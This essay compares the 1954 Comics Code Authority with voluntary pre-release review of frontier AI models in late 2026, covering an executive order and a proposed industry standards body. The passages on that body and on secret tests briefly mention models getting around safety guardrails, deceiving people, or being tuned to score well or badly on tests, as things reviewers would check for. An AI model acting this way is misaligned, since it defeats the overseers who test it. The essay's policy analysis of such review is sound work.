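# The Comics Code Authority as a Precedent for Voluntary Review of AI Model Releases

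## How American comic books came under industry review

The Comics Code was a set of content rules that American comic book publishers adopted on 26 October 1954 and kept, with revisions in 1971 and 1989, until 2011. Their trade association, the Comics Magazine Association of America (CMAA), owned the Code and paid for the office that applied it, the Comics Code Authority. Reviewers there read each issue before publication. An issue that passed could carry a small seal on its cover that read "Approved by the Comics Code Authority". No law required the Code or the review. Publishers created both partly to head off legislation, in the months after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books were turning children into criminals.

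The AI industry is now building a roughly similar system. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. That month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly planning an industry-funded body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The concern is frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The proposed remedy is release review, in which someone outside the developer's product team tests a model before release. As in 1954, companies are volunteering while facing possible legislation, so it's natural to ask how the older scheme worked and why it lasted. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the way a newsdealer could return an unsold comic.

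### The business

The comic book industry was still young in 1954. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) dated the modern format to 1935. It estimated that monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, when more than 650 titles brought in around $90 million a year. These figures are rough, as the committee admitted, because many of the newer publishers did not report to a circulation bureau. A typical comic book was a 32-page pamphlet that cost ten cents.

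Nearly all children read comics, and so did many adults. Moore's *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* cites an estimate of about 70 million American readers, more than the number of Americans then under twenty. The publisher Lev Gleason claimed in 1949 that adults bought 40 to 60 per cent of all comics. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the readership estimate also suggests that many readers were adults.

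Nominally, 112 companies published comics, most of them from offices in New York. The largest, Dell, had about a third of the market and published no crime or horror titles. Entertaining Comics (EC) was much smaller and specialised in both genres. Estimates of the size of the crime and horror trade differ. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) gives the figure presented to the senators at the hearings, which was 20 million copies a month, or about a quarter of all comics. The committee's later report put the figure at over 30 million copies printed a month, or a fifth of all comics.

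An issue passed through several companies before it reached a reader. The publisher's editor approved the script and then the drawings, and sent the finished pages to a printer, who seldom printed fewer than 300,000 copies. One of thirteen national distributors decided how many copies each region should get, and often advanced the publisher part of the expected sales revenue. The distributor never handled the copies. It gave the printer address labels, and the printer shipped directly to regional wholesalers, which included about 950 independent firms and some 400 branches of one large company, American News. The wholesalers trucked mixed bundles of comics and magazines to the country's roughly 100,000 newsdealers, who sold them at newsstands and in shops. Each dealer paid for the whole bundle and later got credit for whatever hadn't sold.

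Under this arrangement, the dealers who sold comics to children had very little say over which ones they sold. A big-city dealer might stock 600 to 1,000 titles and had no time to read them. Publishers, in turn, had little say over how shops handled their comics. EC's owner told the senators that he had a strong interest in this but no part in it. The distributors and wholesalers between publishers and dealers were best placed to stop a title from reaching the public.

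### The critics

*The Anti-Comics Backlash in the Press and the Academy*, from Crisis of Innocence, begins its account with "A National Disgrace", a 1940 editorial in which the writer Sterling North warned parents about the new "funny books". Amy Kiste Nyberg, a communication scholar who has written a history of the Code, describes three waves of critics. The first were teachers, who thought comics spoiled children's reading and taste, and who disliked reading that children chose for themselves. Churches and civic groups followed, objecting to scantily dressed women in jungle comics and glamorous villains in crime comics. Psychiatrists joined in after World War II, when juvenile delinquency became a national worry.

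Churches helped organise the campaign against comics. Catholic bishops had founded the National Office for Decent Literature in 1938, which circulated lists of disapproved publications to distributors and local committees. Mitchell (1982) reports in *The "Red-Hot Thrill"*, a chapter of a master's thesis on the controversy, that a New York pharmacists' association adopted the Catholic standards and asked its 6,900 member drugstores to stop selling comics until publishers adopted them too.

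The most influential psychiatrist was Fredric Wertham, who worked for New York's Department of Hospitals and had founded a low-cost clinic in Harlem. In March 1948 he presented the results of a two-year study at a symposium, and two popular magazines publicized them that spring. Wertham largely set aside the teachers' complaints about taste and argued that comics contributed to delinquency, that they had influenced every delinquent or disturbed child in the study, and that they harmed normal children as well as troubled ones. His target was "crime comics", which he defined as any comic that depicts crime in any setting, including Superman. Other psychiatrists disputed the evidence from the start, but that did little to slow the campaign. By September 1948 he was calling for a national law to protect children from such comics.

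That year in Binghamton, New York, pupils of a Catholic school went house to house collecting about 2,000 comics and other magazines, then burned them. Los Angeles County banned the sale of crime comics to minors, though a court later struck the ban down. In Detroit, police censors screened the titles on sale in the city and sent about eighty to the prosecutor, who judged that 48 broke the law. The distributors withdrew them. Several publishers then began sending advance copies to Detroit officials to avoid more trouble. City officials were therefore reviewing some comics ahead of sale before the industry had a working review of its own.

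In *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul*, Ash (2025) argues that the movement against comics ran for almost twenty years, drew on older "decency" campaigns, and grew out of a fear of pictures among people raised on the printed word. On this account, the movement was not Wertham's work alone. The timing supports at least part of this, since North's editorial and the bishops' lists both came years before Wertham's symposium.

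### The code of 1948

The industry had tried to regulate itself once before the Comics Code. In May 1947, thirty-five publishers formed the Association of Comics Magazine Publishers. On 1 July 1948, soon after Wertham's articles had drawn public attention, the association announced a six-point code. It prohibited indecent drawings, obscene language, scenes of sadistic torture, glamorous portrayals of divorce, ridicule of racial or religious groups, and stories that made crime attractive or the police look foolish.

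By the time the code appeared, most members had left the association. Mitchell counts twelve publishers that either belonged or agreed to follow the code, and together they produced less than a third of all comics. The association still hired a lawyer, Henry Schultz, to supervise a review of members' comics, charging $100 for a title with a circulation above 500,000, $50 for one above 250,000 and nothing for the rest. It also recruited an advisory committee of educators and began issuing a seal in 1949.

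The association had almost no way to make publishers comply. In July 1948 it said it was considering a commissioner who could impose penalties, but this seems not to have happened. Publishers who disliked a ruling could resign, and enough did that the review collapsed around 1950. By 1954 the association had two employees, a budget of $15,000 a year and three remaining member publishers, who still printed the seal on comics that nobody had reviewed.

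People at the time disagreed about the cause. Schultz blamed the large publishers for leaving. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed, but also said that the code was vague, that the public had never learned what the seal meant, and that the enforcers were too few and too close to the publishers. Meyer, Dell's vice-president, explained in *Testimony of Mrs. Helen Meyer* that the company stayed out because it "would be used as an umbrella for the crime comic publishers", since a busy newsdealer would see the same seal on everything.

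These explanations mostly fit together. A publisher with a clean reputation gained nothing from the seal and risked lending its good name to others. A publisher of lurid comics, such as EC, gained something until the reviewer asked for changes that reduced sales. The Senate committee wrote that EC's owner had resigned rather than meet the code's standards. He told the senators that he left mainly because of money, as his share of the costs would have been $2,000 when only about a tenth of publishers belonged. Both reasons could be true. Paying for a review that about nine-tenths of competitors skip is a bad bargain even for a publisher who doesn't mind the rules.

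### The hearings

Congress had already looked at comics twice. In 1950 Senator Estes Kefauver's committee on organised crime consulted Wertham and then sent a questionnaire to officials, child guidance experts and publishers, most of whom rejected a link between comics and delinquency. A House committee on pornography touched on comics in 1952, with little result. The third inquiry, which mattered most, began in June 1953, when the Senate created a Subcommittee to Investigate Juvenile Delinquency, with Robert Hendrickson of New Jersey as chairman and Kefauver as a member. The subcommittee turned to comic books the following spring.

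Nyberg credits Wertham's renewed attack for that turn. Hendrickson said instead that witness after witness at the subcommittee's earlier hearings around the country had brought up comics unprompted, an account Mitchell repeats in another chapter, *The Fifth Horseman*. The two accounts don't really conflict, since a women's magazine had run an extract from Wertham's forthcoming book in November 1953.

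The subcommittee held hearings in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. Wertham's book, *Seduction of the Innocent*, came out on the first day, and he testified that afternoon, at length and with few interruptions. He told the senators that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry", but he proposed only an age limit on sales. In the passage quoted by the CBLDF (2014), a legal defence fund for comics, he asked for a way to stop shops from displaying or selling these comics to children under 15, and did not object to a father buying one. Unlike the Comics Code, this limit would have left publishers free to print what they liked for adults.

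William Gaines, the 32-year-old owner of EC, had asked to appear and spoke later the same day. In *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, he claimed credit for starting horror comics in the United States and argued that delinquency came from a child's real surroundings, not from fiction. The subcommittee's lawyer, Herbert Beaser, then asked whether he would keep anything out of a magazine for a child's sake. Gaines replied, "My only limits are bounds of good taste, what I consider good taste."

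Kefauver held up an issue of EC's *Crime SuspenStories*. The cover showed a man with a bloody axe holding a woman's severed head, and Kefauver asked whether that was in good taste. Gaines said that it was, for a horror comic. He said a cover in bad taste might show the head held a little higher, with blood dripping from the neck. Kefauver pointed out that blood was coming from her mouth. Gaines replied, "A little." The *New York Times* put the testimony on its front page.

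People usually, and rightly, remember the exchange as a public relations disaster, but it also exposed a real problem. Gaines had a standard and could explain quite precisely where a cover would cross the line, but the standard was his own and only he applied it. A little later, Hendrickson asked whether a magazine like the one in front of him would have met the 1948 code, which Gaines had once subscribed to, and Gaines said it would not.

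Another witness, Lauretta Bender, a psychiatrist at Bellevue Hospital, thought children understood fantasy better than adults supposed. She also sat on the advisory board of National Comics, the publisher of Superman, and the senators were suspicious of experts paid by publishers. The session on 4 June dealt mostly with distribution. Newsdealers complained of tie-in sales, in which wholesalers held back popular magazines from dealers who refused crime and horror titles. Distributors flatly denied this, and the subcommittee never settled who was right. In its 1955 report, it rejected government censorship and left the industry to regulate itself.

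### The publishers organise

Several weeks after the hearings, before the report came out, Gaines called some of the publishers together and proposed an association that would sponsor research into comics and delinquency, handle publicity and fend off legislation. According to Mitchell's chapter *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (1982), the nine publishers who came voted first to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. That would have ended EC's best sellers. Gaines told them it wasn't what he'd had in mind and walked out.

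The other publishers went on without him. In August they decided to hire a well-known judge as a "czar", like the film industry's censor and the commissioner of baseball, at a salary of $40,000 meant to keep him from taking bribes. On 7 September they announced the CMAA, with seventeen publishers and John Goldwater of Archie Comics as president. Nine days later they named New York City magistrate Charles Murphy as czar, and he started on 1 October at a salary of $14,000. Murphy said that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone in a case to blame comics for a youngster's misdeeds. But he took the job only on the condition that members cancel their horror titles, and thirty-five titles disappeared before the code existed.

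The CMAA adopted the Code on 26 October. It had 41 provisions, compared with six points in the 1948 code, and members pledged to accept all of the administrator's decisions under it. By December, 28 of the 31 publishers had joined. Dell still refused, for much the same reason as before. Gilberton, the publisher of *Classics Illustrated*, also refused, saying its products weren't comic books. Gaines held out until about the end of the year, then gave in because wholesalers would not carry his comics without the seal.

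Nyberg gives the main dates of what followed:

- **October 1955.** Gaines resigns from the CMAA after a dispute over a story, closes his comic book line and concentrates on *Mad*, a magazine outside the Code's reach.
- **February 1971.** A looser Code takes effect and lifts the ban on horror comics. Marvel publishes a Spider-Man story about drug abuse that year without the seal, after the CMAA has refused permission for it.
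- **Late 1970s and 1980s.** Only Archie, DC, Harvey and Marvel remain active in the CMAA. A new system, the direct market, grows up alongside the newsstands: specialist distributors sell straight to comic shops, with or without the seal.
- **1989.** The CMAA revises the Code again, at DC's urging.
- **2001.** Marvel leaves and rates its own comics.
- **January 2011.** DC announces that it is dropping the seal. Archie, the last publisher still using it, soon does the same.

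## What the Comics Code required and what it did to comics

The 1954 Code had a preamble, 41 numbered rules and one unnumbered rule. Thirty-two of the numbered rules applied to stories and art, and nine to advertisements. History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil* reprints the full Code from the Senate committee's report.

| Subject | Rules | What they dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 12 | Sympathy for criminals, criminal methods, violence, kidnapping, respect for officials, the word "crime" on covers |
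| Horror | 5 | Gore, lurid drawings, alluring evil, monsters, the words "horror" and "terror" in titles |
| Dialogue | 3 | Profanity, mentions of physical disabilities, slang and grammar |
| Religion | 1 | Ridicule of religious or racial groups |
| Costume | 4 | Nudity, suggestive poses, clothing, exaggerated female figures |
| Marriage and sex | 7 | Divorce, affairs, passion, seduction and rape, respect for parents |
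| Advertising | 9 | Liquor, tobacco, knives, realistic toy guns, fireworks, gambling, pin-ups, sex manuals, dubious medicines |

The crime rules extended to the plot. Good had to triumph over evil in every story, and the criminal had to be punished. Writers could not make a criminal glamorous or sympathetic, explain an unusual way of committing a crime or hiding a weapon, or let a kidnapper profit. Policemen, judges and government officials could not appear "in such a way as to create disrespect for established authority". A strict reading of that rule left little room for a story about a crooked sheriff. A milder rule discouraged stories in which criminals caused the deaths of police officers.

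The Code stated that "No comic magazine shall use the word horror or terror in its title." Publishers could still use the word "crime", but its letters could not be much bigger than those of the other words in the title, and it could not appear alone on a cover. A publisher could go on selling a comic called *Crime Does Not Pay*, but not with the first word in giant letters. These conditions were softer than the outright ban on "crime" that some publishers had voted for that summer. The Code was stricter about horror, and banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls, cannibalism and the walking dead by name.

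A reviewer could apply those rules with a list and a ruler, but most of the others called for judgement. The Code prohibited "excessive" violence and "lurid" illustrations, and it required clothes "reasonably acceptable to society". It allowed slang in moderation, though Nyberg writes that the reviewers eliminated it. The unnumbered rule let the administrator refuse almost anything, because it prohibited anything else that offended good taste or decency and was "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code".

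The reviewers also applied a single standard. They approved a comic only if it suited the youngest readers, as Nyberg notes, and had no second seal for comics that suited teenagers or adults. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to this uniformity. In *Censorship of Comic Books* (1955), it accepted that most of the rules were aimed at the bloodier scenes in crime comics, but argued that some had nothing to do with shielding children from horror or bloodshed. The rules on grammar and divorce fit that description. The ACLU did not object to a publisher setting strict standards for its own comics, but it worried that when most of an industry agrees to the same standards, publishers and writers become afraid to depart from them.

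### Murphy's office

Charles Murphy was 44 when he became the first Code administrator. Time's *Horror on the Newsstands* described him as a specialist in juvenile delinquency. According to Mitchell's chapter *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*, he produced a radio programme on which high-school students discussed their problems, and ran a private group that helped teenagers look for careers. He had five reviewers and a budget of $100,000 a year, more than six times the final budget of the association behind the 1948 code.

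In late December 1954 Murphy held a press conference to announce the first comics with the seal. Mitchell reports that his staff had by then reviewed 400 issues of 285 titles. They had rejected 126 stories and ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, or about 14 per issue. The Senate committee had said that comics usually contained three to five stories, so the reviewers were rejecting roughly 6 to 10 per cent of stories. The Code was about nine weeks old, so if the five reviewers shared the work equally, each had read nearly two issues every working day.

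These are Murphy's own figures, and he had good reason to want the office to look strict. The publicity worked. Today in Comics' *Clean Up By Comics Czar* (2011) shows that the story ran in newspapers from Pittsburgh to Melbourne within two days.

A quarter of the changes reduced "feminine curves to more natural dimensions", according to Time's *The Dior Horror Look*. Murphy called the result "the Dior look". Mitchell says this was the most frequent kind of change, which is a little surprising because the reform followed hearings about severed heads. The reviewers also toned down the horror by having artists remove knives from corpses, remove pools of blood, and redraw fanged, wiry-haired witches as more presentable villains.

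### How a review worked

Before printing a comic, the publisher sent the finished original art to Murphy's office, where the staff checked the pictures and words against the Code and suggested changes. These notes could be very brief. One, quoted in the caption of a press photograph of Murphy in A Crisis of Innocence's *Comics Code Authority*, read "Delete distortion in face". The publisher then had the art redrawn or the dialogue relettered, or dropped the story.

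Once the pages passed, the staff marked each one as approved and photographed it on microfilm, and the publisher could print the seal on the cover. Several months later, the staff compared the microfilm with the published comic, as Mitchell describes. The comparison would reveal whether a publisher had restored removed material, but only after readers had bought the issue. The office had no official power over publishers, but most distributors refused comics without the seal, as CBLDF's *Tales from the Code* (2012) explains.

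The first approved issues reached the newsstands in early January 1955. Murphy expected 70 to 75 per cent of members' comics to carry the seal at first, and all of them by late February.

Few altered pages survive in both versions, but Richard Arndt's 2011 article in TwoMorrows' *Alter Ego*, a comics history magazine, includes several. One photograph shows Murphy posing with enlarged drawings of an old woman from a story in *Uncanny Tales*, before and after an artist made her prettier. In an April 1955 western, someone whited out the word "Die!" and the knives in the Indians' hands, but left the white characters' pistols. Jack Kirby, who drew a western called *Bulls-Eye*, complained that the reviewers kept removing tomahawks and "leaving me with a bunch of smiling Indians". But a reader found plenty of tomahawks in the next issue, so the reviewers weren't consistent even within a single series.

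Romance comics changed as much as westerns. The writer Scott Edelman (2022) noticed a strangely empty word balloon in a 1955 romance comic and tracked down the story's first printing, from 1952. For the reprint, the publisher had cut every line that hinted at sex, covered up a nightgown, flattened the chest of the woman wearing it, and changed the story's title from "Caught in the Night!" to "Student Nurse".

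The administrator had the final say on everything from covers to captions, and the Code set out no procedure for appeal. Editors bargained or improvised, often with a printer waiting. In a well-documented case from 1968, when the 1954 rules still applied, the Code office objected to a nearly wordless page about a romantic evening in Marvel's *Nick Fury, Agent of S.H.I.E.L.D.* It objected to some cleavage, a telephone off the hook, and a final embrace. Marvel had no time to send the page back to the artist, Jim Steranko, who lived in another state, so a staff artist fixed the first two. Roy Thomas, an editor, replaced the embrace with a copy of a holstered gun from the top of the page, and said he hadn't noticed the sexual symbolism until Steranko called to congratulate him on it.

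Other disputes were over a few words. In 1976 Gerry Conway, then Marvel's editor-in-chief, exchanged notes with Leonard Darvin, who by then ran the Code office, about a line in *The Inhumans*. Darvin would accept "hang him" or "hang him by his neck", but not a speech that broke off before the speaker named the body part.

The reviewers also missed things. At a New York legislative hearing in February 1955, Wertham brandished a bullwhip and a throwing knife that he said he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic. Murphy responded by producing advertisements for whips that he had rejected, but he and the legislators later confirmed that Wertham was right. Forty-seven comics had carried an advertisement for a catalogue that sold whips and knives. Mitchell reports that Murphy cancelled the advertisements and called their appearance an oversight by his office and two publishers.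 The office had apparently checked the advertisement but not the catalogue.

A citizens' committee in Cincinnati published yearly ratings of comics, which provide a rough outside check. The share of comics it found unobjectionable fell from 41 per cent in 1954 to 37 per cent in 1955, then rose to 57 per cent in 1956. In 1956 it still objected to 105 of the 203 comics that carried the seal, so its standards were plainly stricter than those Murphy's office was enforcing. It objected to only 10 of the 65 comics without the seal, but this doesn't mean that review made comics worse. Wholesalers carried few unsealed comics apart from those of Dell and Gilberton, and Dell's had always been mild.

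### The story of the black astronaut

The best-known quarrel over a review concerned "Judgment Day", a science fiction story that EC first published in 1953. According to the Library of Congress's summary, an astronaut from Earth visits a planet of robots to decide whether it can join a galactic empire. He finds that the robots segregate one another by colour and function, and turns the planet down. The reader doesn't see until the last panel that the astronaut is a black man.

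In 1955 the Comics Code Authority objected to a different story that EC had planned for *Incredible Science Fiction*. EC pulled it and put a reprint of "Judgment Day" in its place, according to Popverse. The Authority objected to that too. Nyberg records at least three accounts of what followed:

- **Gaines's account.** In an interview, Gaines said that the office rejected the story because it showed a black astronaut with sweat on his face, and the Code banned ridicule of any religion or race. He threatened to sue, and the administrator backed down.
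- **Publication without approval.** In a second version, Gaines never got approval, but printed the story with the seal anyway.
- **The business manager's account.** EC's business manager said that the trouble was the robots. Murphy believed on religious grounds that only man had the ability to think.

Later tellings combine these accounts or add to them. Al Feldstein, who wrote the story, recalled in a 1996 book quoted by Popverse that Murphy told him "It can't be a Black man", and that he answered, "that's the whole point of the story!" In Feldstein's version, Gaines threatened to go to the press. According to the blog Codedread, Murphy then gave way but asked EC to remove the beads of sweat, and EC left them in. The Library of Congress agrees with the second account, in which EC printed the story without authorisation.

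The story ran in the issue dated January–February 1956, and the astronaut was still black. In all the accounts, Murphy's office objected, but nobody has established why Murphy objected or whether he ever approved the story. The popular version, in which a censor tried to turn a black hero white, may well be true, but it rests on the memories of Gaines, Feldstein and the business manager, who were all on EC's side of the quarrel with Murphy. Feldstein's words come from a book published some forty years later, and none of these versions is Murphy's own.

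The uncertainty matters less for judging the rules, because Murphy's discretion was very wide on either reading. If he objected to the astronaut's race, he used a ban on attacking racial groups to block a story against segregation. If he objected to the thinking robots, no numbered rule supported him, and he would have needed the catch-all rule on taste and decency. The accounts also suggest how a publisher could fight a ruling without an appeal. Gaines could threaten a lawsuit or bad publicity, or he could print the seal and wait for someone to check the microfilm. He had little to lose because he was about to leave the comic book business.

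### Titles, genres and publishers after 1954

The number of comic titles fell after 1954, but estimates of the drop differ. Mitchell counts 364 titles in July 1954 and 293 in May 1956, a drop of about a fifth. The fan historian Jamie Coville (2008), in *Newsstand Period 1922–1955*, gives a much steeper fall, from 650 titles in 1954 to 300 a year later. Coville's starting figure resembles the Senate committee's, which may include every title published at any point in a year, even one-off issues and quarterlies. Mitchell's smaller drop seems more reliable, because Coville may be comparing two different kinds of count.

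Sales fell faster than the number of titles. The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* estimated that readers bought 90 million comics a month at the peak in 1953, 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million by the end of that year, a loss of more than half. The Senate committee's estimate for 1953 was lower, at 68 million, but even from that figure sales still fell by about two-fifths in two years.

Horror and crime comics nearly disappeared. Publishers replaced them with tamer "mystery" stories, humour, romance and westerns, but Coville says readers did not like the new titles. Since publishers were using westerns as replacements, CBLDF overstates the Code's effect when it claims that the Code ended westerns too. The TwoMorrows article more plausibly claims that comic-book westerns became more childish just as film and television westerns were becoming more adult. Romance comics lasted until the mid-1970s,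 but their adult-looking characters seemed to know nothing about relationships.

Small and medium-sized publishers suffered most. Ace Magazines, EC and Lev Gleason Publications, which had pioneered crime comics, all closed their comic book lines in 1956, according to Ash. St. John and Magazine Enterprises issued their last comics in 1958, *American Comic Book Chronicles* reports. By Coville's count, at least thirteen publishers had stopped publishing comics by then. Ash thinks business went on much as before at larger firms such as National and Marvel, which already had their own strict rules.

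In *Seal of Approval*, which draws on Nyberg's book of the same name, the critic Paul Gravett warns against blaming all this on the Code, and the dates support him. The historian Jean-Paul Gabilliet, whom Ash cites, finds that the number of comics published each year peaked in 1952, two years before the Code. Dell was still growing in 1953, when it sold 435 million comics, some 40 million more than the year before. But the market was crowded, and some of the weaker titles would probably have disappeared without the Code.

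The attack on horror comics also began to work before anyone had written the Code. The 35 titles that publishers dropped to secure Murphy equal about half of the net fall in Mitchell's count. On 14 September 1954 Gaines announced that EC was cancelling its horror and crime comics because distributors were refusing to carry them. He put the cost at $250,000 a year. By the following July about a dozen states had restricted crime, horror or sex comics by law. *Printers' Ink* blamed the falling sales on the drive against horror comics and reported that "solid" comics were still selling well. This is decent evidence that the campaign as a whole reduced sales, but it doesn't separate the effect of the Code from the effects of the boycotts and the laws.

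Television's effect is harder to assess. Nyberg lists it among the causes, and Coville notes that overall newsstand sales had been declining since 1952, which suggests that something broader was affecting magazines. But the case for television rests mostly on timing, and it fits a slow decline better than the loss of tens of millions of monthly sales in two years.

Distribution broke down a little later. The Justice Department had brought an antitrust case in 1952 against American News, the wholesaler that also owned the country's largest newsstand chain. Coville says that American News handled about 300 comics and shrank to a regional business in 1955, the year sales fell most. Ash dates its sudden collapse to 1957 and says that historians have never fully explained it. If Ash is right, the collapse came too late to cause the losses of 1955, and the Code and the campaign around it are the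 likelier explanation. The collapse could still have contributed to the closure of publishers in 1958.

Comparing the publishers that survived with those that didn't doesn't settle the matter either. Harvey, Archie and Dell published mild comics for children, so the Code affected them little or, in Dell's case, not at all. But they also had an easier time with distribution. Harvey's owners were friendly with their distributor, Archie was popular enough to find a new one, and Dell set up its own. Atlas, later known as Marvel, had its own distributor too, but by 1958 its publisher was turning to National, a direct competitor, to get his comics to newsstands.

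## Voluntary release review for frontier AI in late 2026

In December 2026, frontier AI has two voluntary arrangements between companies and the US government, and two overlapping plans for an industry-funded body that would set or run tests. It has no single office like the one that reviewed every comic carrying the Comics Code seal.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show their most capable models to federal agencies before wider release. In July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review frontier models from every developer. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI resembles his proposal. In the Joint Commitment of 29 September, each of the six signatories promised to monitor its own models and bring in an outside auditor. Promises of this kind go back at least to July 2023, when seven AI companies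 told the Biden White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer examines | Reviewer | When | What follows from failing or declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics Code (1954) | Every story, drawing and advertisement in an issue | The publishers' own Code office | Before printing | No seal, so most distributors and wholesalers refuse the comic |
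| June 2026 executive order | A model's hacking ability | Federal agencies led by the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | No known penalty |
| Hassabis's proposal | Hacking, biological and other dangerous abilities, and signs of deception | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days before release | At first nothing; later, no deployment in the US |
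| Standards Authority (planned) | Models, under standards it has yet to write | Unsettled, perhaps outside auditors that it certifies | Before release | Unsettled |
| Joint Commitment | A company's safety controls | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment | No announced penalty |

### The executive order of June 2026

Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House pulled an earlier version of the order at the last minute in May, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing. Trump signed a new version a few weeks later, after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. Its other instructions include speeding up the government's use of AI in cyber defence and giving priority to prosecuting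 AI-enabled attacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

The order's part on model releases gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, leads the group. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting three other senior officials.

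A developer that wants to take part works with the government to find out whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The aim is presumably for the people who defend power grids and banks to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model.

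BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, a change from the May draft. The public would get the model later still, so the government could first see it well over a month before general release. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order apparently sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model just a few days before the partners get it and still be taking part.

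The Comics Code Authority could reject a comic, but the order gives officials no equivalent power over a model. A high score on the NSA's test brings a model into the programme rather than failing it. Officials can then study the model and tell the developer their concerns, but the order creates no licence for them to withhold. Developers can also decline to take part.

Some commentators doubt that declining will be so easy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the programme as "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Neither phrase refers to a legal duty to take part. But a company that sells to the government has an obvious reason not to refuse it a preview. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in early August,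 while the framework was being prepared, technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts.

The choice of the NSA also matters. Ropes & Gray note that it is an intelligence agency, whereas a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology might have seemed the natural choice. The NSA employs some of the people best able to judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Its expertise in other areas is less obvious, and the test that decides which models are covered measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the programme.

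### A framework that few people have seen

The order called for a framework for how all this would work. The administration finished it in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but did not publish it. It was still unavailable on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it. No public version seems to have appeared since.

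Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself.

Keeping the test itself secret is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed hacking exam might help hackers. Keeping the procedure secret too is harder to justify. The Comics Code was vague in places, but any publisher, parent or newsdealer could read all 41 rules and judge whether a comic broke them.

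The results of the reviews, like the rules, are obscure. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Nobody seems to have published an account of how any particular model fared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has used its full 30 days, found anything alarming, or persuaded a company to change or delay a model.

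Charles Murphy at least released figures for rejected stories and altered drawings within about three months of starting work. People could also buy an approved comic and see what he had let through. Users of a new AI model can't check much in this way, because few of them could test for the abilities that worry the NSA.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis set out a more ambitious scheme in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away, and that competition between companies and countries is pushing AI ahead faster than anyone can understand it. He proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage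 firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission.

Industry would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis expects the sum to be large because the body would have to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security.

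The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Open-weight models and models from other countries would be covered if they scored above the thresholds.

At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each covered model with reviewers up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also check whether a model that acts on its own tries to get around its safety guardrails or shows signs of deceiving people. Hassabis also lists good practices, such as putting digital watermarks in AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable by humans.

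The labs would help write the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later the body would develop its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. Outside auditors could do some of the work. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If things became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

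The main difference from the Comics Code is the move from voluntary to compulsory review. Publishers adopted the Code partly to prevent a compulsory scheme. Hassabis treats the voluntary stage as a trial. That seems sensible, because nobody yet knows how to write a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones, and a law requiring companies to pass a bad test could do a lot of harm. But he doesn't say who would decide that the trial had succeeded, or by when. If the labs had a large say, the trial could last indefinitely.

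The moving threshold raises another problem. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to keep pace with AI, which makes sense for a body meant to watch the frontier. But a model might trigger a review in 2027 because it can design a dangerous virus. If the threshold then rises with the leading models, a smaller company could release a model with the same ability in 2028 without review. The body could avoid this by tying the threshold to a fixed level of danger, but it would then have to review more and more models each year.

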